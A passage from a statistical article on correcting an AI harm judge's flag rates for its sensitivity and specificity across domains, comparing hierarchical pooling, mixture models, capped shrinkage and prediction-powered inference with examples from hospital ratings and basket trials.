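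FAR.AI's five domains lie closer to the boundary. If we use the earlier κ of 57 and assume that each raw miss rate is the true rate, pooling would slightly improve the estimate for biology, whose rate is 9.7 points above the average, within its boundary of 10.7. It would worsen the estimate for cyber, whose rate is 12.2 points below the average, beyond its boundary of 7.6. The typical error for cyber would rise from about 5 points to 7, and the pooled estimate would tend to overstate the judge's miss rate. But the raw rates are noisy, and the judge's own verdicts shaped the sample, so these data can't show which domains pooling helps.

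### Which way the harm rate moves

If pooling hides a low sensitivity, the corrected harm rate is too low, because the correction allows for too little missed harm. If it hides a low specificity, the corrected rate is too high, because the correction counts false alarms as harm.

The two mistakes can reverse the order of two domains when they are ranked by estimated harm rate. Suppose 10% of the responses in one domain are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a known specificity of 0.98 there. It flags 5.8% of responses. If the domain has four responses labeled harmful, pooling raises the estimated sensitivity to about 0.78 on average, which gives a corrected harm rate of 5.0% instead of 10%.

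In another domain, only 2% of responses are harmful. The judge has a known sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.94, below the average of 0.99, and it flags 7.6% of responses. With 50 harmless labels and a κ of 200, pooling raises the estimated specificity to 0.98 on average, which gives a corrected harm rate of 6.7%. This domain has a fifth as much harm as the other but now looks worse, so a developer with time to work on only one would probably pick it.

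Overstating harm can delay a release or lead developers to train a model to refuse harmless requests, but it is easier to discover than missing harm. Many false alarms produce a high flag rate, which gives people a reason to read the flagged responses and find that most are harmless. When a judge misses harm, the flag rate is low, just as it would be for a safe model.

When the judge is worse at both catching harmful content and passing harmless content, the errors partly cancel. At a harm rate of 4%, a hidden drop of one percentage point in specificity offsets a hidden drop of 24 points in sensitivity, so a domain where the judge does badly at both will usually look more harmful than it is. The domains that look safer than they are tend to be those where the judge flags little content, harmful or harmless. FAR.AI's biology counts have this pattern, though the sampling could have produced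 it.

### The false alarms that pooling prevents

Without pooling, some cells can look bad by chance. If the judge's true sensitivity is 0.85 in every cell, the chance that it catches at most one of four harmful responses in a given cell is 0.15⁴ + 4 × 0.85 × 0.15³, or about 1.2%. Among 30 such cells, the chance that at least one shows a result this bad is 1 − 0.988³⁰, or about 30%. With two harmful responses per cell, the chance that the judge misses both in at least one of the 30 cells is about 50%.

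These false alarms can inflate the estimated harm rate. In the earlier cell where the judge caught one of four, the corrected rate was 17.4% without pooling and 4.8% with complete pooling. If the judge is equally sensitive everywhere, the estimate without pooling is about three and a half times the true rate.

A poor record on four responses is still evidence of a weak judge, but the probability that the judge is weak depends on how common weak cells are. Suppose that one cell in 30 has a true sensitivity of 0.40 and the others have 0.85. In a weak cell, the judge catches at most one of four harmful responses about 48% of the time, so a cell with that record has a 58% chance of being weak. If only one cell in 100 is weak, the chance falls to 29%. In both cases, it would be wrong to report the raw rate or to shrink every such cell's estimate to 0.75 without checking further. In more than half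 of the weak cells, the judge would catch two or more of the four responses, and no method would flag those cells.

A little more labelling separates the two groups much better. Given ten harmful responses, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 catches five or fewer about 1% of the time, while a judge with a sensitivity of 0.40 does so about 83% of the time. Finding ten harmful responses takes around 250 random labels at a 4% harm rate, which is practical for a few suspect cells but not for all forty.

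Analysts can't avoid the problem by reporting an ordinary interval for the cell that looks worst. That cell usually looks worst partly by chance, so its raw estimate overstates the error rate, and the interval contains the true rate less often than it should. For normally distributed estimates, Hoff and Tokdar prove that any interval method that guarantees its coverage after the most extreme group has been selected from the data must have infinite expected width. Every usable method therefore gives up part of that guarantee, and pooling gives it up for unusual cells so that chance distorts the estimates for ordinary cells less.

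### Hospitals with few patients

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, faced this choice when it published death rates for individual hospitals on its Hospital Compare website. The rates covered deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival. The underlying model gave each hospital its own effect on the log-odds of death and drew all the effects from one normal distribution. The hierarchical model treats a judge's sensitivities the same way, with cells in place of hospitals.

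The reason for pooling was also the same. Medicare's administrators commissioned a white paper from a committee of statisticians, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012). The committee pointed out that a hospital with two heart-attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. The national rate was about 16%, and the committee considered a true rate outside 5% to 25% extremely unlikely for any hospital. In 2006, half of US hospitals treated about 15 Medicare heart-attack patients or fewer, and a quarter treated fewer than five.

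The model therefore moved small hospitals close to the national average. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested the model on 208,157 patients in 3,629 hospitals. It significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals, and adding a hospital's volume, the number of heart-attack patients it treats, significantly improved the predictions. In *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) had already found lower death rates at higher-volume hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Their data included 734,972 heart-attack admissions.

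In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2015) measured the size of the error on new patients. They fitted several models to two years of Medicare records and tested them on the next six months. In those six months, the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals, those with 23 or fewer heart-attack patients in three years, treated 1,302 people. George and colleagues matched each of them to five similar patients at the highest-volume hospitals.

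| 30-day death rate | Low-volume hospitals | High-volume hospitals, matched patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Predicted by the Hospital Compare model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Predicted with volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

The pooled model hid more than four fifths of the difference. No single small hospital had enough patients to show that the model's prediction was wrong, but the small hospitals together did. George and colleagues conclude that it was a mistake for the model to treat small hospitals as average. They warn that shrinkage can do harm, and they trace the belief that it can't to a misreading of Stein's paradox, a theorem about estimating three or more quantities at once. The theorem guarantees lower total error under special conditions, but individual estimates can still get worse. George and colleagues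 stress that shrinking toward a badly chosen target can be very damaging.

Ash and colleagues had defended the model before those later results appeared. They argued that a large reduction in the reported variation is right when true differences between hospitals are small, and that hospitals at the extremes in one year tend to be less extreme in the next. On whether small hospitals should have their own target, they took no side, and gave three reasons for caution:

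- Some small hospitals perform well, and a target based on the average small hospital would be unfair to them.
- Low volume might be a result of poor care as well as a cause, if patients and doctors avoid a hospital with a bad record.
- Low volume might indicate that the adjustment for patients' illness works less well at small hospitals, so that their patients were sicker than the records show.

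George and colleagues addressed the second point by repeating the analysis with each hospital's number of beds in 2008, which its later death rates can't have influenced, and still found a strong association. They acknowledge that unrecorded differences between patients could bias their matched comparison, so the third point remains open. But those objections concern why small hospitals had higher death rates, and the predicted rates were 5 points too low whatever the reason.

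The two sides disagreed less than the criticism suggests. Both wanted to shrink the estimates, and Ash and colleagues called evaluating shrinkage targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics a top priority, but preferred to start with characteristics other than volume. Ten years after Silber and colleagues' paper, Glance (2020) still described the underestimate as striking in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association*.

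### When the cells with few labels are also the hardest

Small hospitals caused so much trouble because low volume made their data scarce and was also associated with higher death rates. The estimates that shrank most toward the common average were therefore the ones for which shrinkage was least justified. Ash and colleagues identify this coincidence as the reason the debate was so intense.

An AI judge could also be less accurate in domains with few labels. Few people are qualified to decide whether a response about pathogens or nuclear material is dangerous, and text on those subjects may also be hard for the judge to assess. A language with few available annotators probably also contributed little text to the judge's training. In both cases, the number of labels helps predict the judge's accuracy, which breaks exchangeability.

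In an invented benchmark of 40 cells, 30 are ordinary, with 20 harmful labels each and a judge sensitivity of 0.85. The other ten are specialist, with two harmful labels each and a sensitivity of 0.60. The estimated average sensitivity is about 0.84 because the ordinary cells contain nearly all the harmful labels. With a κ of 20, pooling raises the estimate for each specialist cell to about 0.81. If 5% of the specialist responses are harmful and the judge's specificity is 0.98, correcting the judge's flag rate with that estimate gives a harmful rate of about 3.7% instead of 5%.

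This error is more serious than one weak cell among forty, because all ten estimates are wrong in the same direction. Neither averaging the ten harm rates nor adding unlabelled responses reduces it. But as with the small hospitals, the group's labels can reveal a weakness that no single cell's labels could. The ten cells together contain 20 responses labelled harmful, of which the judge would typically catch 12. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 would catch 12 or fewer only about 0.6% of the time.

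Just as poor care may lead to low volume, a judge's poor performance can lead to a shortage of labels. If developers choose some responses for expert review because the judge flagged them, a cell where the judge misses most of the harm will supply fewer harmful responses to label. With less evidence about sensitivity in that cell, the model shrinks its estimate more, which would hide the judge's weakness there.

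Labels can also be scarce for reasons unrelated to the judge's accuracy. A cell may contain few harmful responses because the tested model reliably refuses those requests, or a developer may have added the category late. FAR.AI's counts are ambiguous evidence that scarce labels and weak judging go together. Biology had the highest miss rate and the fewest labelled responses of the five domains (80), but it also had the largest number of harmful ones (60), which are the responses used to estimate sensitivity. The link is plausible given how labels come about, but five domains can't confirm it.

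### Sharing one judge's error rates between two models

The clearest evidence that pooling can do damage with an AI judge comes from Fiedler's work on complete pooling between tested models. Qwen 2.5 7B stood in for an established model with expert labels, and Gemma 3 12B for a challenger with none. Both answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Sensitivity here is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

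The answer key gives the true accuracy, so Fiedler could check every correction. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest to test the estimates. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The shared correction applies the error rates measured on Qwen to both models. Separate corrections use error rates measured on each model, which requires twice as many labels.

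| Subject, judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
| Biology, Mistral | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
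| Law, Mistral | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to 24.5) |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to 1.1) | −5.6 (−24.5 to 12.9) |
| Engineering, Mistral | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to 12.2) |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to 10.8) | +2.3 (−11.8 to 17.4) |

Six of the eight intervals from the shared correction miss the true difference. Four of them lie entirely below zero even though Gemma was the more accurate model, although its lead in maths was negligible. All eight intervals from the separate corrections contain the true difference, but the biology ones are about 100 points wide, which makes them almost useless to a developer. Prediction-powered inference, which also needs labels for both models, did better than the shared correction at the same total labelling cost. Seven of its eight intervals contain the true difference,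 though in biology it overestimated Gemma's lead by about 10 points.

In biology, the judges' records contained clear evidence against pooling. Mistral accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the intervals for the difference in J excluded zero for both judges. In maths, those intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A developer who pools two groups because a test finds no significant difference in J can therefore be badly wrong.

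The engineering domain shows why J alone is a poor guide to whether pooling is safe. Mistral's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, while its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. These differences partly cancel in J, where the gap of 10 points wasn't significant. They add up in the corrected rate, because lower specificity and higher sensitivity both make Mistral accept more answers than the correction accounts for. The shared correction overestimated Gemma's lead by almost 20 points.

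Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points and gave the judge equal sensitivity and specificity. When J was 0.05 higher for one model than for the other, intervals from the shared correction contained the true value less often than they should, even at moderate values of J, and coverage worsened as J fell. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had larger bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected figures. Correcting the models separately removed much of the bias but could leave the estimates too noisy to be competitive.

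A mismatch of 0.05 in J can also push the estimate of a low harm rate below zero. Suppose a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65 in the calibration data, and both 0.675 in a cell where 4% of responses are harmful. The judge flags 33.9% of that cell's responses, and the shared correction gives a harm rate of −3.7%, even though the judge is slightly better in that cell than the correction assumes.

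Partial pooling reduces these errors more when a cell has more labels of its own. In Fiedler's biology data, Gemma had roughly 183 correct and 56 incorrect answers in the calibration set. With a κ of 20 and Qwen's error rates as the target, those labels would get 90% of the weight for sensitivity and 74% for specificity. The expected error in Gemma's accuracy with Mistral as the judge would fall from about 46 points to 12. It falls by less than the weights suggest because the correction divides by the estimated J, which also moves toward its true value of 0.09.

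A harm cell with two harmful labels is much closer to complete pooling. At the same κ, the model removes only 9% of the mismatch in sensitivity, so nearly all of the error that Fiedler describes remains. The sizes in the table don't apply directly to harm cells, partly because the judges there were weaker than FAR.AI's, whose J was 0.74. The other reason is that about three quarters of the maths and biology answers were correct, so mismatched sensitivity mattered most for those subjects, whereas mismatched specificity matters most at a low harm rate.

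## Can the model be built so that an unusual domain is not pulled to the average?

The standard model pulls a weak domain toward the average because it gives all cells the same target and treats a cell far from that target as almost impossible. Analysts can change the target by adding predictors, or make distant cells more plausible with a heavy-tailed distribution or a mixture. They can also keep the model and cap how far it moves any estimate. The published tests of these methods come from medicine, simulation and, in one case, baseball, and none appears to involve an AI judge.

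### Shrinking toward similar cells

With a predictor, such as whether a cell's content is specialist, the model for sensitivity in cell c becomes

logit(Se in cell c) = β₀ + β₁ × (predictor for cell c) + u, with u ~ Normal(0, σ)

The first two terms give the cell's target, and σ now covers only the differences that the predictor leaves unexplained.

In the earlier example of 30 ordinary cells and ten specialist ones, plain pooling put the specialist cells' harm rate at 3.7% instead of 5%. If the model includes a yes-or-no predictor for specialist content, it pulls those ten cells toward a sensitivity estimated from their own 20 harmful labels, of which the judge typically catches 12. The estimates then centre on the right values but are less precise, because 12 out of 20 is consistent with a sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.81, and so with a harm rate from 3.7% to 8.5%.

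The hospital data are the best real test of adding a predictor. When George and colleagues added patient volume to the Hospital Compare model, it no longer underestimated death rates at small hospitals.

An AI judge's average confidence is an attractive predictor alongside specialist content and language, because a developer can compute it for every cell without expert labels. But a judge that doesn't recognise a dangerous procedure may label it harmless with high confidence, so the developer needs to check against expert labels that confidence predicts accuracy. The prior can also include known facts. For example, Ilia and Aziz use a Beta(1, 0.5) prior, which leans toward perfect accuracy, when they model a person as a judge.

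A predictor helps only if it separates the weak cells from the rest. Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption*, point out that large differences between medical studies often remain after analysts adjust for every recorded characteristic. If a judge is good in nine specialist domains and poor in the tenth, a predictor for specialist content still pulls the estimate for the tenth toward the other nine. Developers should also choose predictors before looking at the error rates, because someone who tries ten irrelevant predictors that are independent of one another has about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.

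### Heavy-tailed cell effects

Analysts can replace the normal distribution of cell effects with a Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape in the middle but gives extreme values more probability. Its extra parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy the tails are. A large ν makes the distribution almost normal.

The two distributions pull a cell's log-odds θ toward the average μ with these strengths, where σ is the normal's spread and ω is the scale of the Student-t:

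normal: (θ − μ)/σ²

Student-t: (ν + 1)(θ − μ) / [νω² + (θ − μ)²]

With a normal distribution, the pull toward the average keeps growing with distance, while with a Student-t distribution it peaks at √ν scale units from the average and then weakens. Suppose the average sensitivity is 0.85, ν is 4, and σ and ω are both 0.6. For a cell with a sensitivity of 0.40, the Student-t pull is about 30% as strong as the normal one. In the cell where the judge caught one of four harmful responses, switching from normal to Student-t lowers the estimated sensitivity from 0.73 to 0.63 and raises the plug-in harm rate from 5.6% to 6.6%.

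Heavy tails can also help the ordinary cells. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022), a paper on estimating many related quantities at once, notes that a few exceptional cases reduce the overall benefit of shrinkage. In a model that assumes a normal distribution, one distant cell inflates the estimated spread, which weakens pooling for every cell. *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution* describes a Student-t model that also detects outlying studies, and a developer could use this to list suspect domains.

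ν is hard to choose. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* warns that the data rarely identify such elaborate distributions. With a handful of labels per cell, the analyst has to fix ν in advance, and that choice determines how much the model pulls a distant cell toward the average.

Panagiotopoulou and colleagues compared 15 models, including normal, Student-t, skewed and mixture versions, in 22 main scenarios. Each scenario had 1,000 simulated meta-analyses of 14 or 26 studies, with 50 to 500 patients in each arm. They found that the models differed little in bias but more in how often their intervals contained the true value. They suggest starting with the normal model and using the others as a check when the data look non-normal. That advice is based mainly on estimates of the average effect, whereas a developer with a weak domain needs the estimate for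 that domain, usually from far fewer than 50 labels.

### A cell that may stand alone

A mixture allows for two possibilities: a cell either belongs with the others or has nothing to do with them. Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed this exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, in 2016 for basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients at once, each called a basket. Schmidli and colleagues had used a similar mixture in 2014 to stop data from past control groups from dominating a new trial. For a judge's sensitivity, the model is

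logit(Se in cell c) ~ Normal(μ, σ) with probability π

logit(Se in cell c) ~ Normal(m, v) with probability 1 − π

The model estimates μ and σ from all the cells in the common distribution, while the analyst chooses fixed values for m and v, which describe a cell outside that distribution.

The model can have more than one common distribution. Wojciekowski, in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, reruns a design for four baskets with one common distribution centred on a response rate of 10% and another on 30%. Each basket has a 25% prior probability of belonging to each distribution and a 50% prior probability of standing alone. A developer could similarly use one distribution for domains the judge handles well and another for those it handles badly.

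The cell with one harmful response caught out of four shows how the mixture works. Give 90% of the prior weight to the common distribution, Beta(17, 3), which has a mean of 0.85 and a κ of 20. Give the other 10% to a uniform distribution, in which every sensitivity is equally likely. The chance of catching exactly one of four is 1.9% under the common distribution and 20% under the uniform one. The cell's own result therefore raises the stand-alone weight to

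(0.10 × 0.200) / (0.10 × 0.200 + 0.90 × 0.0192) = 0.54

The cell's estimated sensitivity is 0.75 if it belongs with the others and 2/6, or 0.33, if it stands alone. The weighted average is 0.53, which raises the plug-in harm rate from 5.5% under plain pooling to 7.9%.

That figure averages two different possibilities, harm rates of about 5.5% and about 13%. The 95% interval runs from about 5% to 52%, after excluding sensitivities below 0.06, which are inconsistent with the cell's 6% flag rate. Plain pooling gave an interval of 4.6% to 7.4%. A developer who uses a mixture should report the interval and the stand-alone weight along with the average.

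The result depends heavily on the prior weight:

| Prior weight on standing alone | Weight after 1 of 4 caught | Estimated sensitivity | Plug-in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.71 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 35% | 0.60 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 54% | 0.53 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 91% | 0.37 | 11.4% |

*How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) says that trial designers often have little or no information for choosing this weight. It is also hard to estimate from the cells. Suppose there are 40 cells, each with four items labeled harmful. The expected number of cells where the judge catches at most one of the four is about 0.8 if no cell stands alone and about 2.4 if one in ten does, and chance can easily produce a difference that small.

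The choice of stand-alone distribution also matters, and a vaguer one doesn't make the model more cautious. A normal distribution on the log-odds scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 puts most of its probability on sensitivities near 0 or 1. It therefore gives a lower probability to one catch out of four than the uniform distribution does, and the stand-alone weight reaches about 36% instead of 54%.

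The next table shows where the mixture with a 10% prior weight has lower or higher error than plain pooling (κ = 20). Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points, with plain pooling before the arrow and the mixture after it.

| Harmful labels in the cell | Typical cell, sensitivity 0.85 | Weak cell, sensitivity 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 → 7 | 41 → 32 |
| 4 | 3 → 6 | 38 → 29 |
| 20 | 4 → 4 | 23 → 14 |

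With 20 harmful labels, the mixture greatly improves the weak cell's estimate and barely worsens the others. With four labels, it doubles the error in typical cells, and it reduces the total squared error only if more than about one cell in 27 is as weak as this one.

A judge can also be unusual in one error rate and ordinary in the other, as FAR.AI's biology counts suggest. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (2025) handles the equivalent problem for a drug's toxicity and efficacy with a four-component mixture, which lets a basket share both quantities with the others, only toxicity, only efficacy, or neither. If a model of an AI judge had to pool both error rates or neither, plentiful evidence of ordinary specificity would keep a cell in the common distribution and hide a low sensitivity.

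### How the mixtures did in simulated trials

The response rate in a basket trial corresponds to the judge's sensitivity. A basket where the drug fails, although it works in the others, corresponds to a domain where the judge has low sensitivity. Falsely concluding that the drug works in that basket corresponds to mistaking a poor judge for a good one in that domain.

In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) simulated five baskets of 13 patients. The response rate was 15% in baskets where the drug failed and 45% where it worked. They set each method's threshold so that the method falsely claimed the drug worked 10% of the time when it failed in every basket. When the drug worked in two, three or four baskets, the plain hierarchical model's false-claim rate in the remaining baskets ranged from 21.6% to 42.1%. When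 it worked in four, EXNEX with a 50% prior weight had a false-claim rate of 16.1% in the fifth.

Daniells and colleagues also tested a modified version that sets each basket's weight by how closely its results resemble the others'. Its strictest form analyses a basket alone unless another basket has exactly the same observed response rate. With four working baskets, this strictest form had a false-claim rate of 11.2%.

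In a further 20,000 simulations per method, they drew the true response rates at random:

| Method | False claims that the drug works | Real effects found | All five baskets judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Plain hierarchical model | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| EXNEX, 50% prior weight | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |
| Modified EXNEX, strict | 2.7% | 83.9% | 61.2% |

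EXNEX kept most of the plain model's gain in detecting real effects and avoided much of its increase in false claims.

In *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes*, Schmitt and Baumann (2024) found almost no difference between the plain model and EXNEX. They divided 100 patients among five baskets of 10 to 50. In one arrangement, the drug failed in two baskets of ten patients and had some effect in three larger ones. The false positive rate in the first small basket was 18.4% with the plain model and 18.2% with EXNEX. When the drug worked only in one basket of ten patients, the plain model detected the effect 24.3% of the time and EXNEX 23.9%.

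The likely reason is that Schmitt and Baumann tuned the models to give the most correct decisions on average over all their scenarios, which put 80% or 90% of EXNEX's weight on the common distribution. Daniells and colleagues fixed that weight at 50%. A developer who tunes a mixture for average accuracy can therefore lose most of its protection for unusual domains.

*A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) reports that an EXNEX design for choosing drug doses improved a combined score for correct choices in 67 of 70 simulated scenarios, and that the effect of borrowing depended on where the best doses lay.

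### Capping how far an estimate moves

Efron and Morris, two American statisticians, proposed a more direct remedy in the early 1970s. They wanted to keep most of the benefit of shrinkage without its large errors for values far from the average. Their limited-translation rule uses the pooled estimate if it lies within D standard errors of the raw one. Otherwise, it moves the raw estimate D standard errors toward the pooled one and stops:

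|final estimate − raw estimate| ≤ D × standard error

A distant estimate then shifts by a fixed amount instead of a fixed fraction of its distance from the average. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) gives an explicit formula for this kind of shift when combining two data sets.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the rule on 18 baseball players. They used each player's first 45 attempts at bat in 1970 to predict his batting average (the share of attempts that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente because he was known to be exceptional. He hit 0.400 in his first 45 attempts and 0.346 over the rest of the season. Full shrinkage predicted 0.290, while capping the shrinkage at 0.68 standard errors gave 0.351.

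The cap made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who began at 0.178 and later hit 0.316. Full shrinkage predicted 0.244 and the capped rule only 0.218. The cap kept Munson's estimate close to his unlucky start, just as it had kept Clemente's close to a start that reflected real talent. Over all 18 players, total squared error was 17.6 for the raw averages, 5.0 with full shrinkage and 5.8 with the cap. In theory, the cap lowers the largest possible expected squared error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, while keeping 80% of full shrinkage's overall reduction in error.

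The analyst still has to choose D. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) compares estimators of a single unknown departure from a simpler model. A capped estimator and a simple empirical Bayes estimator had the same worst-case risk, 1.25 times that of the raw estimate. When there was no departure, the capped estimator had a risk of 0.42 and the empirical Bayes estimator had 0.47. The paper rates both among the best choices, so a cap does not clearly beat ordinary shrinkage in that problem.

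In the cell where the judge caught one of four harmful responses, capping the pull toward the average at 0.68 standard errors limits the estimated sensitivity to 0.41, which gives a plug-in harm rate of 10.3%. The cap is applied on the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used for batting averages. But it relies on a normal approximation that breaks down with fewer labels. If the judge misses both of two harmful responses, the cap keeps the estimated sensitivity just below 0.06, which at a 6% flag rate implies that more than 100% of responses are harmful.

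Schmitt and Baumann instead capped how much information a basket can borrow. In their best-performing method, a basket can borrow no more patients from each larger basket than it has itself. This method detected the drug's effect in the single small basket 38.9% of the time, against about 24% for both hierarchical models. But the limit applies to each pair of baskets, so it weakens as the number of baskets grows. With 40 cells, a cell with two harmful labels could still borrow up to 78 from the others.

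### Cells with two harmful labels or none

Heavy tails, mixtures and caps all depend on the cell's own results to show that it is unusual. With the 10% prior weight used above, very small samples give these results:

| Harmful responses caught | Stand-alone weight | Sensitivity, plain pooling | Sensitivity, mixture | Chance of this result if true sensitivity is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 10% | 0.85 | 0.82 | – |
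| 0 of 1 | 27% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 60% |
| 1 of 1 | 6% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 0 of 2 | 56% | 0.77 | 0.48 | 36% |
| 1 of 2 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 48% |
| 2 of 2 | 5% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 16% |

Two misses out of two raise the stand-alone weight sharply, but a judge with a sensitivity of 0.40 produces that result only 36% of the time. With one miss or none, the weight barely rises or even falls. On average, the mixture estimates this judge's sensitivity at 0.68, which is better than the 0.81 from plain pooling but still far too high. Among many ordinary cells, at least one can easily show two misses by chance, so that result doesn't prove the judge is weak there.

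That coincidence also defeats the strict rule that Daniells and colleagues tested, because a cell with two harmful labels can only have an observed sensitivity of 0, 0.5 or 1. In a benchmark with one weak cell and 39 ordinary ones, each with two harmful labels, the rule would single out the weak cell only about 15% of the time. Their simulations don't cover samples this small. The smallest basket had seven patients, and when the drug worked only in that basket, EXNEX detected the effect about as often as an analysis without pooling. Schmitt and Baumann excluded baskets with fewer than ten patients to ensure that each had enough information.

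In a cell with no harmful labels, the prior weight on the cell standing alone largely determines the uncertainty in the model's estimate. The lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity is 0.67 if that weight is zero, 0.49 if it is 5% and 0.25 if it is 10%. At a 6% flag rate and a specificity of 0.98, those sensitivities correspond to harm rates of about 6%, 8% and 17%. Predictors can still move the cell's estimate using evidence from other cells, but that evidence is relevant only if the judge makes similar mistakes in them.

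## Can cells share information without assuming that the judge errs alike in them?

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's estimate in each cell using only that cell's expert labels, so it doesn't need the judge to make similar mistakes in different cells. Data from other cells can still narrow a cell's interval, but they help little if the judge answers only yes or no.

### Correcting the judge with the cell's own labels

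For one cell, the estimate is

corrected harm rate = harmful share of labelled responses + λ × (flag rate among all responses − flag rate among labelled responses)

The tuning weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At λ = 0, the estimate does not use the judge's verdicts. At λ = 1, it equals the judge's flag rate among all responses minus the judge's average error on the labelled ones, where a false alarm counts as +1 and a miss as −1.

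In the earlier cell, the judge flags 6% of responses and caught one of four harmful ones. Suppose experts labelled 50 randomly chosen responses and the judge also flagged one of the 46 harmless ones, so it flagged two of the 50, or 4%. The labels alone give a harm rate of 8%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 8 + (6 − 4), or 10%. The λ that best fits these labels is 0.44, which gives 8.9% and an approximate 95% interval from 1.5% to 16%. Partial pooling with κ = 20 gave 5.5%, with an interval from 4.6% to 7.4%.

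The method stays valid no matter how the judge errs, because the experts label a random sample of the cell. On average, the judge flags the same share of a random sample as of the whole cell, so the term that λ multiplies averages zero. Even a judge that flags at random adds noise but no bias. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the analyst fixes λ in advance. Only the interval needs a large sample, because it relies on a normal approximation. In simulations from *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a crude prediction rule made the intervals longer, but they still contained the true value about 95% of the time.

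If experts read mostly flagged responses, as in FAR.AI's sample, the argument fails unless the analyst weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

With unlimited judged responses, the best λ is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels, divided by the variance of the verdicts. For a yes-or-no judge, this equals the harmful share of flagged responses minus the harmful share of unflagged ones. If 4% of responses are harmful and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98, the best λ is 0.63. With 50 labels, the approximate standard errors are:

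| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, using the cell's own labels | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.9 points |

Using the judge therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of labels. The advantage over Rogan–Gladen grows when the judge is weak, because prediction-powered inference doesn't divide by Youden's J. Chen and colleagues tested this on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with 40 to 50 labels and judges whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with prediction-powered inference using a tuned λ, and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

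### Shrinking toward the cell's own flag rate

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, add sharing between cells as a second stage. Applied to an AI judge, their method has three steps:

1. Calculate the prediction-powered estimate in each cell with that cell's best λ, and its variance σ².
2. Move the estimate toward the cell's flag rate. The estimate keeps a weight of ω/(ω + σ²), and the flag rate gets the rest, so noisier estimates move further.
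3. Choose one ω for all cells, by minimising an estimate of the squared error averaged over them.

The third step works without knowing the true harm rates. If w is the weight that a cell's prediction-powered estimate keeps, and c is the covariance between that estimate and the flag rate, the estimated squared error for the cell is

(2w − 1)σ² + 2(1 − w)c + (1 − w)² × (prediction-powered estimate − flag rate)²

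Li and Ignatiadis prove that this is correct on average. If flag rates are usually far from the prediction-powered estimates, the last term penalises heavy shrinkage, so the method chooses a large ω.

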